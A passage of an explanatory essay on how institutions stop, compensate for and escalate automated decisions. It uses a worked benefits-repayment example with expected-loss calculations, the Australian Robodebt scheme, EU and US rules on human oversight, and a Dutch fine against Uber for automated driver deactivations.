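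For the deductions, it is safer for the payments service to make only those that the agency has confirmed since 20 March than to make all except those on a list of exclusions. If the confirmation gets lost, no deductions happen in April, which delays the agency by a month but takes no money from anyone who doesn't owe it. If the list of exclusions gets lost, all 1,000 deductions go ahead. For benefit payments, where stopping does the harm, a list of exclusions would be safer.

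The agency could apply the same rule to the letters by telling the mailing house to post only those with a new release number. Either way, the contracts must include the rule, and someone must have the power to invoke it in time.

### Compensation

Compensation is the only option left for the 30 wrong letters that claimants have already received. It is a new action that makes up for an earlier one, such as a refund or a letter of correction.

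Stopping an action is easy to confuse with reversing it because software engineers do both. A database can undo a change that it hasn't yet committed, and nobody can tell afterwards that the change was made. Once the change is committed, other people and programs may have acted on it. Engineers therefore split long jobs into steps and write a counteraction for each step that might need one, an arrangement called a saga. If a customer cancels a trip, one program refunds the flight and another releases the hotel room. The bank statement still shows both the payment and the refund, and the airline may have turned away another passenger in the meantime.

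The repayment letters are similar. Suppose a claimant who owes nothing gets a demand for 200 euros on 5 March and borrows the money to pay it. The agency can return the 200 euros and send an apology. It can also pay the interest on her loan if she tells the agency about it, but she may never do so. And it can't give her back the weeks in which she believed she was in debt.

Zhu and Wang stress that compensation is a separate piece of work that needs its own authority. This follows from the stopping procedure, because nobody can start anything new under the approval of 1 March after the cut-off, and a correction letter is new. If the agency sends the corrections to the contractor under the old order number, the fence will hold them along with the wrong letters. Organisations that automate their stops should therefore approve the usual compensations in advance, under a different number.

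Compensation also depends on assumptions. A refund is correct only if the claimant has paid and nobody has refunded her yet. If the agency doesn't know whether a deduction went through, an automatic refund could pay someone who never lost any money, and the agency would then have to reclaim it. The agency should resolve every "cannot tell" case before it starts to compensate, unless the person needs the money urgently.

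Other offices may also have acted on the wrong letter. Suppose a housing office recorded the debt and reduced the claimant's rent support as a result. Refunding the debt would not restore that support. The agency would have to tell the housing office, which would then need to review its own decision. The agency can do this only if it has kept a record of everyone who received the original result.

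Letting an action finish can be reasonable when whoever made the mistake also bears the loss. An online seller who refunds a customer 5 euros too much, for example, can accept the loss. If the agency relied on compensation instead of stopping the repayment batch, it would save itself work, but the 38 claimants with excessive deductions would wait until May for their money.

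## Escalation: who decides, by when, and what happens meanwhile

The agency can stop the wrong deductions only if someone with the power to order it hears about version 8 in time. The official who signed on 1 March may be on leave, and a caseworker who notices the new data probably can't order the payments service to stop them. She has to escalate the question, which means passing it to someone with more authority, along with a deadline and a rule for what happens meanwhile.

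Escalation brings a question about an approval to someone who can refresh the approval, by making a new decision on current facts, or suspend or withdraw it. A notification only passes on information. If the tax office emails the agency to say that version 8 is out, nobody has to answer and the deductions go ahead. An appeal normally comes from the person affected, after the decision, and concerns her own case, so one claimant can win while the agency goes on deducting too much from 37 others.

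### What an escalation path has to specify

| Element | In the repayment batch | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| What sends a case up | Version 8 changes a record behind an approved deduction | Each caseworker decides whether to mention it |
| A named recipient with power to stop the action | The head of repayments, whose orders bind the contractor and the payments service, or her deputy | The question reaches someone who can only pass it on |
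| The information sent | The approval, both versions of the 140 incomes, the new sums and the location of each letter | The recipient can't see the problem |
| A deadline earlier than the commit point | 26 March at 17:00 | The answer comes after the file has locked |
| The state of the action meanwhile | The letters wait, and the payments service treats all deductions as unconfirmed | The contractor goes on posting |
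| The rule if nobody answers | Deductions with unchanged records and sums go ahead, and the other 140 don't | The software's default setting decides |
| Who confirms that downstream work has stopped | A named caseworker, using the contractor's and the payments service's own records | The agency assumes that its order worked |

To set the deadline, the agency works backwards from the commit point:

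> deadline = commit point − time to carry out the order − time to check it

If the payments service needs a day to change its file and the agency needs a day to check the result, an answer on 27 March is already too late. The whole path could then run as follows:

- **20 March:** The agency's comparison program finds the 140 changed records. It holds the letters that nobody has posted yet and sends the case to the head of repayments.
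- **21 March, noon:** She must have acknowledged the case by now. Otherwise it goes to her deputy, who has the same powers. Letters to people with unchanged records can go out.
- **24 March:** Caseworkers finish reading the 140 cases and send her the new sums.
- **26 March, 17:00:** Her decision is due. If there isn't one, the rule for silence applies.
- **27 March:** The payments service receives the confirmed deductions and returns the list it will carry out. A caseworker compares the two lists name by name.
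- **28 March:** The file locks.

There is a separate deadline for acknowledging the case because people are often away. Without it, the agency would not discover until 26 March that nobody had opened the file.

Finding a recipient with enough power is harder when several organisations are involved. Reid and colleagues divide deployments of AI agents into three tiers: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share agreed rules, or the agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. In the first tier, escalation can end with a single manager. In the second, it needs a contact in each organisation, because nobody can stop everyone's agents. In the third, there may be nobody to escalate to, which is a good reason to keep actions that might need stopping off the open internet.

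### What to do if nobody answers

At 17:00 on 26 March, the system has to do something even if the head of repayments hasn't replied. The comparison that helps an official decide whether to suspend an approval works here too. With p as the chance that the approval no longer covers a case, H as the harm of acting wrongly and D as the cost of delaying a right action, holding is better when

> p·H > (1 − p)·D

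For a rule about silence, someone has to make this comparison beforehand.

Suppose the agency were about to collect each debt in one payment instead of in monthly deductions. A wrong collection might cost a claimant 900 euros, counting the rent she then can't pay, and delaying a correct one might cost the agency 50. Before anyone has compared the two data versions, each of the 1,000 cases has a 14% chance of being among the 140 with a changed record. Going ahead would cost 0.14 × 900 = 126 euros per case on average, and holding would cost 0.86 × 50 = 43, so the rule should be to hold. With these costs, holding is better whenever the chance of a changed record is above about 5%.

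Only 38 of the 1,000 sums turned out to be too high, so the risk is 3.8% rather than 14%. At that rate, going ahead costs about 34 euros per case and holding costs 48, so holding every case would no longer make sense. The path above therefore has different rules for the 140 cases and the other 860.

Holding an urgent payment is often worse than making it. Suppose a family without money for food is due an emergency payment of 200 euros, and a record used in the decision has changed. If the agency makes the payment and it is wrong, the agency loses 200 euros. If the payment is right and the agency holds it over a long weekend, assume the harm to the family is equivalent to 600 euros. With a 14% chance of a mistake, the expected loss from paying is 28 euros, and the expected harm from holding is equivalent to 516 euros. In this example, the agency should pay unless the chance of a mistake is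 above 75%.

Sometimes a smaller action is better than either. The agency could pay 100 euros now and the rest after a review. If the first 100 euros buys the food, waiting for the rest might do only 100 euros of harm. The expected cost is then 100 euros whatever p is, because the agency loses 100 euros if the payment was wrong and the family suffers 100 euros of harm if it was right. Paying half is the best choice when p is between 50% and 83%.

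p should be the rate among cases that nobody has answered, which may differ from the average. Suppose reviewers receive 100 cases, 14 of which the approval no longer covers. They answer the 60 easiest, including two of the 14. The approval doesn't cover 12 of the remaining 40, so p is 30%. If H is 200 and D is 50, going ahead has the lower expected loss at the average of 14% (28 against 43 for holding), but holding has the lower expected loss at 30% (35 against 60 for going ahead).

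The inequality also assumes that silence is accidental, but a manager can deliberately not reply, either to get an action she wants when the rule is to go ahead or to block one she dislikes when the rule is to hold. In both cases, no decision carries her name. An institution can discourage this by recording a missed deadline as the recipient's own decision.

### How many cases reviewers can handle

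A well-designed escalation path can still fail if it receives too many cases. Suppose an agency's programs escalate 120 cases a day, and each takes ten minutes to review. Three reviewers with six hours each have 18 hours, enough for 108 cases, so 12 are left over every day.

After 18 working days, the backlog is 216 cases, or two full days of work. If each case has a deadline of two working days and reviewers take the oldest first, cases start to miss their deadlines at this point. From then on, about 12 cases a day, a tenth of the total, are decided under the rule for silence, although the agency still promises in its procedures that a human will decide every case.

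If managers asked reviewers to spend nine minutes on each case, 120 cases would take exactly 18 hours, leaving the team no spare time. If one reviewer were then ill for a day, 40 cases would be left over, and the team could catch up only by working even faster. Given the evidence on approval fatigue, faster reviews are also likely to be worse. A fourth reviewer would raise capacity to 144 cases a day and clear the backlog of 216 in nine working days.

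Escalating fewer cases often saves time. If the program in the repayment batch escalated only the 50 cases with a different sum, caseworkers would need a little over eight hours instead of 23. An error in the program's own calculation could then go unnoticed, so someone should still read a sample of the other 90.

Reviewers should start with cases whose commit point is near and whose default would do the most harm. If they take the oldest case first, an emergency payment can end up waiting behind 216 routine ones.

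AI agents can produce questions much faster than benefits software does. According to Reid and colleagues, one way multi-agent systems may fail is that oversight saturates faster than humans can intervene. An agent that can escalate a thousand times an hour therefore needs a limit on how many of its actions can await a decision, and it should not start new ones once it reaches that limit.

### Robodebt

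Australia's Robodebt scheme is probably the best-documented case in which doubts about an automated decision reached many people but did not stop it. The Department of Human Services ran the benefits system, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law. From July 2015, Human Services compared the income employers had reported to the tax office with the income benefit recipients had declared. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, recipients had to explain any discrepancy. If they didn't, Human Services spread the reported income evenly over the fortnights in the period and treated any resulting overpayment as a debt.

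Suppose someone earned 13,000 dollars in the first half of a year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits. Averaging gives her an income of 500 dollars in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she could appear to owe money for the months when she earned nothing.

The law required officials to use actual fortnightly income. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a guide to the Royal Commission's findings, traces how warnings about this moved through the government:

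| When | Who raised a doubt | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 to January 2015 | Lawyers and policy staff at Social Services | Human Services removed the references to averaging and legislative change from its draft proposal |
| 2016 to January 2017 | A compliance officer at Human Services | She went to her supervisor, her directors and finally the department's secretary, who did not engage with her concerns |
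| January 2017 | The acting secretary of Human Services, who asked for legal advice | The secretary told staff to stop working on the request, the Commission found |
| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government | Social Services withheld its legal advice of 2014 |

Several people could have stopped the scheme or forced a decision about it. The Social Services minister in 2015 signed a brief stating that averaging needed a change in the law. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee a month later didn't mention averaging and promised "no change to how income is assessed". The Commission found that he should have asked about the contradiction. The Human Services minister in 2017 believed that Cabinet's decision bound him. The Commission accepted this but found that he could still have investigated the problems and escalated them to a more senior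 minister. The Ombudsman could investigate the scheme and report on it, but could not halt it.

*'Compromised' in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) recounts that Social Services received another warning, in outside legal advice, in August 2018 and did not urgently pass it to Human Services. The government did not ask the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, for advice until August 2019. He gave it in September, but one of the two departments did not learn of it for another six weeks. InDaily's *Morrison Govt minister denies dismissing advice that robodebt was illegal* (2023) reports that a minister who took office in May 2019 told the Royal Commission that his department had not given him earlier advice from the government's own solicitors.

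The scheme continued until November 2019, according to the *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. By then it had run for more than four years, and almost five had passed since the first legal advice. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) dates its final end to mid-2020 and records that Human Services conducted 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 afterwards. About 81% of the reviews therefore came after the scheme's probable illegality had, in the Commission's view, become apparent. Not every review led to a debt. The government repaid A$746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion.

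Many people received warnings, and some had the power to stop the scheme. But those with that power often didn't have the legal advice, and nobody had to answer a warning by a particular date. The escalation path also didn't settle what would happen to the debts in the meantime. The New Daily (2023) reported a former chief counsel's evidence that he had not considered what might happen to people with debt notices while the department waited for the Solicitor-General. The department did suspend averaging for some unfinished reviews from February to August 2017, but resumed it with the legal question still unresolved.

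Robodebt's rule for silence applied to recipients. If they didn't respond, the department averaged their income, and 28 days after a debt notice it could begin to withhold part of their benefits automatically. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients did not respond. Human Services had found in 2014 that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand. If we take 95% as p, holding is better unless delay does more than 19 times as much harm as a wrong debt. Some of the differences may have been small or in the recipient's favour, so the rate of harmful errors may have been lower, but it would have to be far lower to justify going ahead.

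The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they won't, and that they bring significant tribunal decisions to senior officials. It also recommended that they not recover a debt while someone disputes it, unless a law expressly allows them to. The government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, some only in principle.

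The three-month limit would not be enough by itself, because it has no rule for what happens to the scheme while the lawyers finish. Human Services conducted about 27,000 reviews a month from early 2017 to November 2019. At that rate, a three-month wait would have allowed about 82,000 more reviews.

### What the law requires

Laws on automated decisions generally require that a person can intervene, but they contain much less about when that person must answer and what happens in the meantime.

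**The EU AI Act.** Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to rely automatically on its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. An article in the National Law Review concludes that oversight must be substantive and not just a procedure. Once these duties apply to benefits systems, they will help ensure that the person who receives an escalated question has the power to act and understands what she sees, but Article 14 sets no deadline for her answer.

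Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, decisions that a law authorises and explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, cites European guidelines that say human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

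Article 12 gives an organisation a month to tell the person what it has done about her request, and two more months in complex cases. A claimant who asked on 20 March could therefore get an answer within the deadline but after the deduction. Other articles offer some protection in the meantime. Article 18 lets someone who disputes the accuracy of her data have its use restricted while the organisation checks it, with an exception for important public interests. Article 21 lets someone who objects to processing for a public task require the authority to stop unless it demonstrates compelling grounds to continue. If the authority demonstrates nothing, it has to stop, so silence favours the person.

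The Dutch data protection authority applied Article 22 when it fined Uber 824,990,000 euros in August 2026. Uber had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French regulator CNIL, reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions, which cost drivers their income on the platform while the deactivations lasted. Uber replied that the fine is disproportionate and that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber has appealed, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026).

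If the findings stand, the dispute shows why the timing of a review matters. A driver who asks for a human review after deactivation can't work while she waits. If the system had escalated the case before deactivating her, she could have kept driving in the meantime. That would be too dangerous if she were suspected of a violent offence, but if her average rating were falling, a few more days would probably do little harm. A regulator can punish a company for having no escalation path and deter others from omitting one, but it can't replace that path. In this case, more than 170 drivers complained through a French human rights association in 2020, six years before the fine.

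In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21, which gave US federal agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. This is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The practices include testing, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular use, but must explain in writing why compliance would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

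This comes closer to an escalation path than the two European articles do, because it names an official and sets a default, which is that the use must end if the agency neither complies nor obtains a waiver. But the default applies to whole systems, so it wouldn't settle what to do with 1,000 payment instructions whose data changed last week. The waiver also lets an official inside the agency decide whether its own work is important enough to continue, which is a weak safeguard if that official is under pressure to keep the system running.

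### Is a human recipient enough?

Human review can catch errors that software misses, but many policies promise a "human in the loop" as if that were enough. Software checks only the premises its designers listed, while a person may notice that a claimant has died or that a rating fell because of one malicious customer. Someone reading the flagged accounts at Uber could at least have caught the obvious mistakes.

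Robodebt is strong evidence that reviewing individual cases isn't enough. Staff ran the first version of the scheme largely by hand, and in 2017 the department added a manual step before it calculated an averaged debt. The debts were still unlawful because the staff were applying a faulty rule. A reviewer who can correct single cases but can't question the rule will pass the same error each time. She also needs to be able to escalate the problem to someone who can suspend the rule.

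A defender of human oversight could reply that honest and careful officials would have stopped Robodebt. The Royal Commission did find dishonesty. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) also concludes that a former deputy secretary of Social Services intentionally misled the Ombudsman, or tried to, partly by leaving out the 2014 advice. A list of elements would not have made these officials honest, and they might have met a deadline with a misleading answer, much as Social Services obtained legal advice in 2017 that the Royal Commission described as "cover".

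But a human recipient still isn't enough, because an institution can't know in advance that its recipients will be honest, informed and willing to deliver bad news. The elements of a path make escalation depend less on these qualities. If averaging had stopped automatically whenever a legal question stayed open for a month, officials would have had to record a decision to restart it. They could still have hidden a warning, but would have found it much harder to ignore one.

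Where the recipient's own department benefits from the action, the escalation path should also include someone outside the department who can order a temporary stop. Outsiders know the system less well and may stop actions that were fine. Under the inequality, that risk seems worth taking for debts collected from people on low incomes, because H is high and a short delay does the state little harm. For emergency payments, letting an outsider stop everything could do more harm than the errors it prevents.

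An institution can test its escalation path by changing a record behind a harmless dummy payment, without telling anyone, and then checking whether someone with the power to stop the payment does so before the commit point. If the payment goes out, the test also shows at which step the escalation stalled.
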